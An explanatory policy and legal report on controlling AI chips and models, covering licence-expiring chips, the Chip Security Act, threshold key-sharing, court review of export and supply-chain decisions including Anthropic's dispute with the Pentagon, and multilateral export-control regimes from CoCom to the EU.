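In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that work only while their licence is valid. In one design, a licensing body signs a file that names the chip and allows it a certain amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, counts down the allowance, and stops or slows when it reaches zero. The owner then needs another file. According to Axios, versions of this technology exist, but the think tank thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attackers. Countries would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip, since buyers could otherwise choose one without it.

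Unlike an ordinary chip, which keeps working unless someone acts to cut the owner off, a chip with an expiring licence stops working unless someone renews the licence. A lost email, a strike at the licensing office or a broken server could therefore stop a data centre that nobody meant to punish. The annual licences for the chip plants in China also have to be renewed, but a plant whose licence lapses can at least finish the day's production while its lawyers contact officials in Washington.

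### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, deals with where chips are located. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. The mechanisms would have to reliably show, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Commerce could choose signals from the chip, inspections or company statements. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a smuggler who knew the date could move the chips back for the day.

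Nvidia's position on controls built into chips is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company argued in August 2025 that such controls would help hackers and destroy trust in American technology. It had a commercial reason to worry, because China's internet regulator had just summoned it over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. CyberScoop repeats Nvidia's objection and describes the Chip Security Act as mandating a kill switch.

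The bill's wording, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, contradicts that description. Under that wording, nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that hinders the chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". But the Fund, which supports the bill, overstates this when it says that the bill prohibits such mechanisms, because Nvidia could still choose to build a kill switch and Congress could still demand one later.

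In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

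Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that at the end of November the company announced a new requirement for cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. They must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of its products for BIS audits. Nvidia therefore now requires some customers to adopt a form of what its trade association had called potentially infeasible. Its security objection still has force against expiring licences, because a stolen key or a blocked server could affect thousands of machines at once. The objection is much weaker against a location check, which cannot stop a chip from working.

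The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026) listed it among three chip bills expected to join the Senate version. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated with the House. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that this text would tighten China's access to AI chips and that the House could vote on it within days. The article mentions three chip-related measures, presumably the three bills listed in July.

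### Three keys out of five

If chips needed a licence to run, the licensing body would hold a great deal of power. One way to share that power is to give five holders a key each and design the chip to accept a shutdown instruction only if three of them have signed it. The holders might be the chip maker, the supplier's government, the host government, a group of buyers and an international body. Shared keys already protect part of the internet's address system. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, needs at least three of the seven key-holding officers at a site before it can use the master signing key.

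Suppose each holder judges a case wrongly one time in ten, independently of the others. If a customer deserves to keep its access, a holder acting alone wrongly withdraws it in 10 percent of cases. Under a three-of-five rule, the customer wrongly loses access only if at least three holders make that mistake. The chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081, because there are ten ways to pick three holders from five. The chance of four errors is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045, and the chance of five is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. The total is 0.00856, or about 0.86 percent.

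If a customer deserves to lose access, the group fails when at least three holders wrongly refuse to sign. The arithmetic is the same, so this also happens in 0.86 percent of cases. Changing the number of signatures required makes one error less likely and the other more likely.

| Signatures needed to withdraw | Wrongly withdraws | Wrongly fails to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| One holder acting alone | 10% | 10% |
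| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two of five | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five members to agree before cutting off a customer almost eliminates wrongful withdrawal, but it also means that a single mistaken refusal lets a dangerous customer keep access. If each member independently makes that mistake 10 percent of the time, the group fails to stop a dangerous customer in 41 percent of cases (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41).

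The balanced rule is not always the best one. If the holders review 1,000 customers and only one is dangerous, three-of-five cuts off about nine innocent customers for every dangerous one. Four-of-five would cut off about 0.5 innocent customers on average, but would have an 8 percent chance of missing the dangerous one. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the dangerous customer could do.

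If all five holders must sign to renew an expiring licence, any one of them can end it by not signing. The rule therefore produces the result in the "any one of five" row of the table, with wrongful withdrawals in 41 percent of cases, even though it sounds cautious. A holder that wanted to avoid that result would insist that licences renew by default, with signatures needed only to stop renewal.

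All of these figures assume that the holders judge independently, which real holders often would not. If three of the five always followed Washington's lead, the three-of-five rule would be wrong as often as Washington, or 10 percent of the time. If only two voted together, the error would be 2.8 percent. Holders with no political loyalty to each other can also make the same mistake because they read the same intelligence report. If a shared source led all five to the same judgment in half of all cases, and they judged independently in the rest, the error would be about 5.4 percent, over six times the figure for fully independent holders. Five governments that had all relied on the one jailbreak demonstration behind the June order would have judged little better than one government. A holder with its own technical staff and sources would therefore improve the result more than several extra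 holders without them.

Dividing a key also limits only the actions that require the key. Requiring three of five signatures could prevent Washington from switching off the Malaysian university's 64 chips on its own, but BIS could still refuse the next shipment, as the United States once stopped sending fuel to an Indian nuclear plant. Nvidia could stop the software updates, and the Malaysian government could cut the power to the building.

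## Can a refused or cut-off party go to court?

When a US agency refuses a permit, the applicant can usually ask a federal judge to review the decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, a court can set aside a decision that ignored the evidence, broke the agency's own procedures or had no rational explanation. A company that BIS refuses an export licence does not have that option, so if it loses its appeal to the Under Secretary, its case is normally over, even if the official misread the file.

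### The bar on review

A US statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4821, exempts decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the chapter on judicial review. The exemption covers licence refusals, "is informed" letters and the Entity List. It also removes the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule, which helps explain how the Bureau of Industry and Security could bring its November controls into force before taking comments.

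Congress made an exception for fines, requiring BIS to offer a company a hearing on the record before it imposes a civil penalty. An exporter accused of shipping chips without a licence therefore gets more protection than one whose licence application failed.

A court can still stop an agency that acts wholly outside its legal powers (*ultra vires*), but *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how little this helps. Commerce put Changji Esquel, a yarn spinner in Xinjiang, on the Entity List in July 2020 over allegations of forced labour, which the company denied. The company argued that the Act did not allow Commerce to list anyone for human rights abuses inside China. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the listing. Whether or not the mill had used forced labour, the company had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated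 a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory". It could not, because the Act gives Commerce broad residual powers and includes protecting human rights among the purposes of export control.

This kind of claim would not help the Malaysian university either. If BIS confused the university's research partner with a firm under sanctions, that would be a factual mistake made within BIS's powers, which a court cannot correct through such a claim.

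The dispute over whether answering a prompt is an export fits an *ultra vires* claim better, because it concerns the limits of Commerce's powers. But the challenger would have to show a clear violation, so the uncertainty Harvard Law Review found in the June order's legal basis favours the government. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2025, in a case about storing nuclear waste, that *ultra vires* claims rarely succeed. In an ordinary APA case, the judge would instead decide independently what "export" means, as the Court told judges to do in 2024.

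### What the Constitution adds

The Fifth Amendment prohibits the federal government from taking life, liberty or property without "due process of law", which usually means notice and a chance to be heard. Congress cannot easily keep due process claims out of court. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though the law left dismissals to the director's discretion. Lawfare applied that reasoning to one of the procurement laws the Pentagon used against Anthropic. Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims either, so courts should still be able to hear them.

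The claimant first needs an interest that the Constitution protects, and a refused applicant may not have one. The Supreme Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. An exporter that holds a licence has a better argument than an applicant hoping for one, though BIS can weaken it by pointing out that its regulations allow revocation at any time.

A company might also base a claim on its reputation. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, it has a protected interest if the government damages its name and also takes away a legal right or status. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), officials had posted notices naming people as excessive drinkers, which made it illegal to sell them alcohol. The Supreme Court held that a person was entitled to a hearing before officials named them this way.

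If there is a protected interest, the court decides how much process the government owes by weighing three things, set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

- what the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of that safeguard.

The government had stopped Eldridge's disability benefits, and he lost his case because the Court thought that the written procedure was reliable enough and that a hearing could wait until after the payments ended. So a company can have a protected interest and still have no right to a hearing in advance.

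The D.C. Circuit applied the test to a national security decision in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training site. On the advice of CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. A statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the court held that it could review the procedure. It ruled that Ralls was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut that evidence, but that the government could keep the classified evidence secret. However, Ralls already owned the projects, which gave it a much stronger interest than a buyer waiting for chips would have.

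The same court extended this protection in *Hesai v. Department of Defense*, on 18 August 2026. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for vehicles, had challenged its place on the Pentagon's public list of "Chinese military companies". The court found that the listing damaged Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts and financial assistance. The Pentagon had to notify the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before making the decision, unless it could show a particular need for urgency. Because the court found only procedural errors, it left the listing in place and sent the matter back to the Pentagon to give Hesai a chance to answer.

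A company on the Entity List could cite *Hesai*, because BIS also names companies publicly without hearing from them first. BIS would reply that losing access to American exports is not like losing eligibility for government contracts, since nobody has a right to those exports. The company could answer with *Constantineau*, where the government also published a name and made it illegal for others to sell that person a product. The comparison is promising but largely untested for export controls.

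### Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) tested these principles on an AI developer. The facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which decided the case without a trial.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide the service. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies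 that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

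The department wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael prepared on 2 March. Hegseth relied on it when he signed the formal designation the next day. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and the department's regulations assign this risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

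The technical part of the memorandum did not hold up in the lawsuit. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. It also could not see the department's prompts, and the department and its cloud suppliers tested each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the government's claim that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

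Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on most of its claims. On free speech, she held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views on military AI. The evidence included the officials' own posts, the references to the press in Michael's memorandum, and the fact that nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public.

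On due process, Lin relied on *Hesai*. The designation labelled Anthropic an adversary and took away its right to compete for government work. Advance notice would have had obvious value, because the company could have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models. The government had shown no urgency, and it could not plead secrecy because it had filed the entire record on the court's public docket.

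Lin also held that the department had broken the procurement statute it relied on, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, which she read as covert action, not open disagreement over a contract. The Secretary must also determine that nothing less intrusive would work, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth had signed a statement that there were no less intrusive alternatives, but neither the record nor his six letters to congressional committees contained any discussion of them. The ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic had no basis in any statute, and the government did not defend it.

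Lin cancelled the designation and the ban on contractors, and prohibited the agencies from enforcing the President's order. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps. The department can still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, in a summary updated on 19 October, mentions no appeal against the August judgment. At that date, the government's earlier appeal, against Lin's temporary order of 26 March, was still open.

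### The opposite result in Washington

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company can challenge an exclusion under that Act only in the D.C. Circuit and, according to Lawfare, must do so within 60 days after notice. Anthropic filed on 9 March, five days after receiving the notice. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company did not get the determination behind the notice until 19 March, so it filed before it could read the decision it was challenging.

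In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called this "relatively contained" compared with having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. It found no violation of due process or free speech, and it read "supply chain risk" far more broadly than Lin had. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning. The 2018 Act covers attempts to "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its operation. The majority held that neither word implies a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for acting were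 irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk.

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference, since the older one refers to an "adversary" and the 2018 Act to "any person". But the constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because they concern the same dispute and nearly the same decision. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could act immediately on urgent security grounds, an exception that *Hesai* also allows. Lin's finding of no urgency fits the evidence better, because the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude and was still negotiating a new contract the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

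Even so, the Washington decision currently matters more for other companies. A trial judge's ruling in California does not bind other courts, while the D.C. Circuit hears every challenge under the 2018 Act. The Washington decision also lets the Pentagon keep excluding Anthropic despite the company's win in California.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree. That prediction is based on only three major cases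 since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

### Foreign parties

The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Those with substantial connections to the United States are an exception. In 2001, for example, the D.C. Circuit gave due process protection to an Iranian opposition group that had an office in Washington and claimed an interest in a small bank account.

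The Malaysian university has neither. Setting up an American subsidiary might not help, because the subsidiary's constitutional rights would not extend to the university. In the 2020 case, the Court treated a foreign organisation and its American affiliate as separate legal persons.

A foreign party can still claim that an agency exceeded its powers, as Changji Esquel did. This is the hardest claim to win, but the parties that most often need an export licence to obtain American AI chips are mostly left with it.

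### Customers and the Legion case

A customer has a different problem, because the government's order is addressed to someone else. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials withdrew a nursing home's certification, and its residents argued that they should have had a hearing because they would have to move. The Supreme Court disagreed because the government had acted against the home and the harm to the residents was indirect. The Commerce Department could make the same argument about companies that lost access to Fable 5 in June.

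One of those companies, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, did sue. It makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relied on Anthropic's models. It filed its complaint in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the order, and named Commerce Secretary Lutnick among the defendants. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block in the meantime. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

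Legion was better placed to sue than most customers because its developers included Canadians working from Canada, whom the order directly barred from using the models. A company with only American developers would have had to explain why the government was responsible for its loss, since Anthropic had chosen to shut the models down for everyone.

Legion argued that Fable's answers were exempt as "informational materials", but that exemption limits only sanctions, and Lutnick had relied on export control law. Legion had a stronger argument that using a model over the internet is not an export, though Legion still had to get past § 4821 and meet the strict test from *Changji Esquel*.

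Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling on Legion's claims has been reported. The withdrawal gave Legion what it had asked for, but judges normally dismiss a case as moot once there is nothing left to cancel. They can make an exception for an order that always ends too soon for a court to review it, but Legion would have to show that it was likely to face another one. Compensation is also unlikely, because the federal government is generally immune from claims for money unless Congress has agreed to them. A 19-day shutdown can therefore do lasting damage to a small company without any court deciding whether the order was lawful.

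When a developer makes the decision itself, the Constitution does not apply, because it limits the government, not private companies. A paying customer can rely only on its contract, which often allows the developer to suspend access, and a refused applicant usually has no contract.

OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request falls between the two. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce a private company into punishing someone's speech. But in another case that year, it dismissed a suit by social media users because they could not show that government pressure had caused the platforms' decisions against them. A customer left off OpenAI's list would have the same difficulty proving that government pressure caused the refusal, and would also have to show that the refusal violated a constitutional right.

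### Exporters in Britain and the EU

A British exporter refused a licence can appeal to the licensing authority and then ask the High Court for judicial review. Britain has no equivalent of § 4821. The court can examine whether officials understood the law, followed a fair procedure and reached a rational decision. It gives ministers wide latitude on security, but they sometimes lose. In 2019, after a challenge by Campaign Against Arms Trade, the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had licensed arms sales to Saudi Arabia unlawfully because they had not assessed whether earlier Saudi strikes in Yemen had broken international humanitarian law. The government retook the decision and resumed licensing, and a second challenge by the group failed in 2023. Both times, the courts examined the licences even though the group was neither buyer nor seller.

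In the EU, national authorities decide most licences for goods with civil and military uses, so an exporter sues in its own country's courts. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy when those authorities apply EU law. In 2013, in a case about a man refused entry to Britain, the EU's highest court ruled that a government citing state security must still disclose the essence of its reasons. The court had already held in the *Kadi* rulings that people under UN sanctions have a right to be heard. An exporter of AI chips would probably rely on both the 2013 ruling and *Kadi*.

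These courts usually send an unlawful refusal back for a new decision, so winning doesn't guarantee a licence. They also cannot review BIS's decisions. A Dutch distributor that needs American permission to ship Nvidia chips to Malaysia faces the same bar on judicial review as a distributor in Texas.

### What each party can claim in a US court

| Party | Possible claim | Main obstacle | What a win would probably bring |
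|---|---|---|---|
| Refused foreign buyer | BIS plainly acted outside its powers | Does not cover mistakes of fact, and a buyer with no US presence has no constitutional rights | A new decision by BIS, not the chips |
| Company on the Entity List | The same, plus due process if it has substantial US connections | It must show that it lost a legal right or status as well as its good name | Notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply, possibly while still listed |
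| US model developer | Due process and free speech, plus breach of the statute if the government excluded it as a supplier | Courts defer on security, and § 4821 limits claims against export orders | Cancellation of the order, though agencies could still buy from a competitor |
| Model customer | Against the government, that the order exceeded its powers; against the developer, breach of contract | The harm is often indirect, the order may end before a ruling, and the contract may allow the suspension | An end to the order, after which the developer decides whether to restore access |

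## How have groups of states run export controls together?

A court can review only its own government's decisions, but a buyer refused in one country can often order from a seller in another. Since 1950, groups of supplier governments have tried to stop one member from selling what another has refused to sell. They have used three main designs, and one hypothetical sale can illustrate all three.

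Suppose Germany refuses to license 64 AI chips for the Malaysian university because one of the university's partners once shared an address with a firm under sanctions. The university then orders the same chips from a seller in Japan. (A real sale would probably need an American licence too, which the example leaves out.)

### CoCom's veto

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, met in Paris from 1950 to 1994. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom had no founding treaty, but its members agreed on lists of embargoed goods. A company needed an exception to sell a listed good to a communist country.

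The company applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it took the request to the committee, which had to agree unanimously. Under this design, Japan would present the university's order in Paris, and any other member, whether Germany, Portugal or Luxembourg, could block it alone.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for the US Congress, includes these figures on exception requests.

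| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 0.9% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 1.2% |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 3.4% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 2.9% |

These refusal rates are surprisingly low for a committee in which any member could veto a request. CoCom had 15 members in 1977. If each of the other 14 had independently objected to one request in ten, 77 percent of requests would have failed (1 − 0.9¹⁴ = 0.77). In practice, it was mostly the United States that used its veto. It objected to 30 of the 31 requests refused that year. In 1976 the committee refused none of the 457 American requests and 36 of the 600 from other members.

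The number of refusals also understates the veto's effect. In 1976, governments withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million of sales that the committee approved. Some of those governments had probably learned that an objection was coming. Others had to wait because the United States often missed CoCom's deadline of 18 days, plus extensions, and its delegates frequently could not explain why. Exceptions made up less than 1 percent of members' exports to the embargoed countries between 1971 and 1975, according to Raanan (1991) in *For Whom the Bell Tolls*.

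CoCom members could get around a veto by using a "national interest exception", which let them go ahead despite an objection, but they did so only about 12 times in 30 years. It was easier to export without asking the committee. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes how this hurt Cyril Bath, an American company that applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because the Soviets could get similar presses from France, and took the case to CoCom. France had broken the rules by exporting such presses without asking the committee, but it never admitted this, so CoCom refused the American sale.

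### Nine axes on the machine, two on the form

CoCom's worst known failure involved exports that the committee was never asked to approve. In 1981 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million, and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The machines could cut smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), they could move along nine axes at once, and CoCom's rules banned machines with three or more independent axes. But Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that the machines had only two, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that the controllers were for less advanced equipment. Both governments approved the exports.

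It is unclear how the sale came to light. In one account, an employee of the Japanese trading firm that arranged it reported it to CoCom. In another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. In neither account did a routine check uncover the sale. When allied governments then investigated their own exporters, they found more offences, according to Bown (2023). In a statement, the White House blamed "the shortcomings of national export control systems" (Reagan Library, 1987).

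That diagnosis seems right. Any of the fifteen governments in CoCom could veto a sale, but they all depended on one licensing office to read the application properly, and CoCom had no inspectors of its own. Requiring another government's approval would therefore not have revealed the seven axes left out of the application.

### Denial notices and the no-undercut rule

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, followed in 1985 after Iraq used poison gas. In both groups, each member decides on its own export licences without a group vote. A member that refuses a licence sends the others a denial notice, and they consult that member before approving the same sale.

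The Australia Group calls this its "no undercut policy". Before a member licenses an export "essentially identical" to one that another member has refused, it must consult that member, unless the refusal has expired or been withdrawn. Despite its name, the policy doesn't require the other member's consent, so Japan would have to consult Germany about the university but could then approve the chips anyway.

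This design lets members share information without giving every member a veto. It also gives Germany a reason to review its file. But the university, where someone knows that the sanctioned firm moved out years ago, has no part in the conversation. If Japan simply trusts the notice, it will repeat Germany's mistake and refuse too. The university may not know that a notice exists, because members must keep the information they exchange confidential.

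Refusals can also affect other organisations in the buyer's country. In its guidelines for nuclear exports, the Nuclear Suppliers Group asks members to be especially restrained with sensitive equipment when more than one of them has active denial notices against organisations in the same country. A careful laboratory could therefore find it harder to buy such equipment because members refused exports to organisations it has never dealt with.

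### Wassenaar, where each state decides alone

In 1996, CoCom's members replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), and they let Russia join. Under its rules, one member's denial of a sale does not oblige the others to refuse it. A member that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of a denial must tell the others, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. So Japan could ship the university's chips first and inform Germany afterwards.

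Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can no longer veto each other's sales, but all 42 must still agree to any change in the rules, such as adding an item to the common list. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, that has often been impossible. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions. WorldECR (2024) pointed out that members cannot easily expel Russia either, since it would not vote for its own removal. Members have still agreed on some changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries, including those on lasers, cameras and parachutes.

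Other members have worked around the veto by agreeing on controls among themselves. By May 2025, all EU countries had committed to controlling further items, which the EU could then add to its own list (European Commission, 2025). The latest EU update adds some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The EU published it on 19 November 2026 (AEB's *Check your material master* (2026)), the same day as the BIS rule on remote computing.

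In 1987, the US National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* supported requiring every member's agreement to add an item to CoCom's list, but not to remove one. The panel warned that if a single objection could keep an item on the list, the other members would pay lip service to the control and enforce it poorly. BIS still requires a unanimous vote to remove a company from its Entity List.

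### The EU's version

EU countries share one control list, but each licenses its own exporters. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) combines all three designs.

Suppose the university's second seller is French. Germany must notify the other EU countries and the Commission when it refuses the licence, and also if it later suspends or revokes a licence it has granted. Before approving the French sale, France must check for valid denials covering essentially the same item and the same buyer, and consult Germany. France can still approve the sale, but must then explain its decision to the other EU countries and the Commission. Germany must review its denial within three years and then revoke, amend or renew it.

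If the French seller's chips were in a warehouse in Rotterdam, however, France would have to consult the Netherlands, which would have ten working days to object. A Dutch objection would bind France, so in that situation the EU has a veto like CoCom's, although only one country holds it. Other member states can ask France to refuse or revoke the licence if they fear for their own essential security interests, but France does not have to agree.

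An EU country can also require a licence for an item because it is on another member state's national list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. This lets countries extend a control without waiting for Wassenaar, but exporters have to follow more than one government's list.

### What the buyer could find out

| Regime | Effect of Germany's refusal on the second seller | What the university learns | Can it answer? | Can an outsider check? |
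|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Germany can block the sale | Whatever the seller passes on | Only through the seller's government | Not individual cases, because the committee kept them secret |
| NSG and Australia Group | The second government consults Germany | Possibly nothing about the denial notice | The guidelines give it no role | No, because notices are confidential |
| Wassenaar | The second government reports an approval afterwards | Possibly nothing about the denial | The rules give it no role | No, because members exchange the reports privately |
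| EU | The second government consults Germany and must explain an approval | Whatever the exporter or national law provides | The exporter can appeal under national law, but the buyer's rights vary | Courts can examine single cases, and the Commission publishes totals |

Only the EU gives the exporter a reliable way to contest a refusal, through national courts rather than the consultation between governments. France explains an approval to other governments, not to the university.

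CoCom could have been more open without publishing secrets. The National Academies panel proposed giving members a searchable file of past decisions, which would have helped them treat similar requests alike. It also proposed publishing approved and refused cases after a delay of perhaps six months, with commercially useful details removed. Neither measure would have helped Cyril Bath, because France never submitted the sale in that case to CoCom, so there would have been no decision to record or publish.

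### Are supplier groups cartels?

States outside these groups have complained about them for decades. Parties to the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were promised access to peaceful technology. Critics argue that a club of suppliers deciding who gets it breaks that promise and protects its members' industries. China, which belongs to the NSG but not to Wassenaar or the Australia Group, sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution along these lines in 2021. Brockmann (2025) writes in *The Australia Group at 40* that the group has recently faced renewed criticism.

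The suppliers reply that the same treaties forbid them to help anyone build these weapons, and that a refusal achieves little if a competitor then fills the order. They also deny holding back ordinary trade. Wassenaar's founding text, quoted in a WTO publication, states that the arrangement "will not impede bona fide civil transactions", but it gives a refused buyer no way to enforce that commitment.

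The evidence that members abuse these groups for profit is thin. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment in the 1970s that countries blocked each other's sales until they had a competing product of their own. The National Academies panel looked for signs that the United States had used CoCom this way and found none. But it did find that some smaller governments asked industry advisers to assess other members' requests, which raised suspicions that companies were learning about their rivals' business.

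The critics have a better case about the effect on buyers. Under a no-undercut rule, sellers are expected not to compete for a customer that one of them has turned away, which is how a cartel behaves, whatever the motive. An innocent customer can lose every supplier at once, and its government has no vote if it is outside the group. India eventually joined Wassenaar and the Australia Group, but China blocked its application to the NSG.

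Supplier states would find it harder to defend controls on AI chips as a way to prevent proliferation, because no treaty bans advanced AI in the way that treaties ban chemical weapons. Some American chip rules, such as the January terms for China, also openly protect domestic customers. A supplier group that enforced similar conditions would struggle to rebut the charge that it was a cartel by citing proliferation.

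### Chips, weights and online models

Denial notices suit chips fairly well. A chip has a model number, a published speed and a buyer, so two governments can usually tell whether they are looking at the same sale. Lying about what the product can do, as Toshiba did, would also be harder, since anyone can look up an H100's specifications. A smuggler is more likely to lie about the customer, and a notice from another government could expose that.

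But consultation helps only if the important suppliers take part. CoCom had trouble with neutral Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the goods on its lists. Similarly, China is outside Wassenaar today, and the Chinese company Huawei makes AI chips, although far fewer than Nvidia. The United States also needs other governments' consent less than it did, because its rules already cover most advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Joint control matters more for chipmaking machines, because the Netherlands and Japan have important suppliers of their own.

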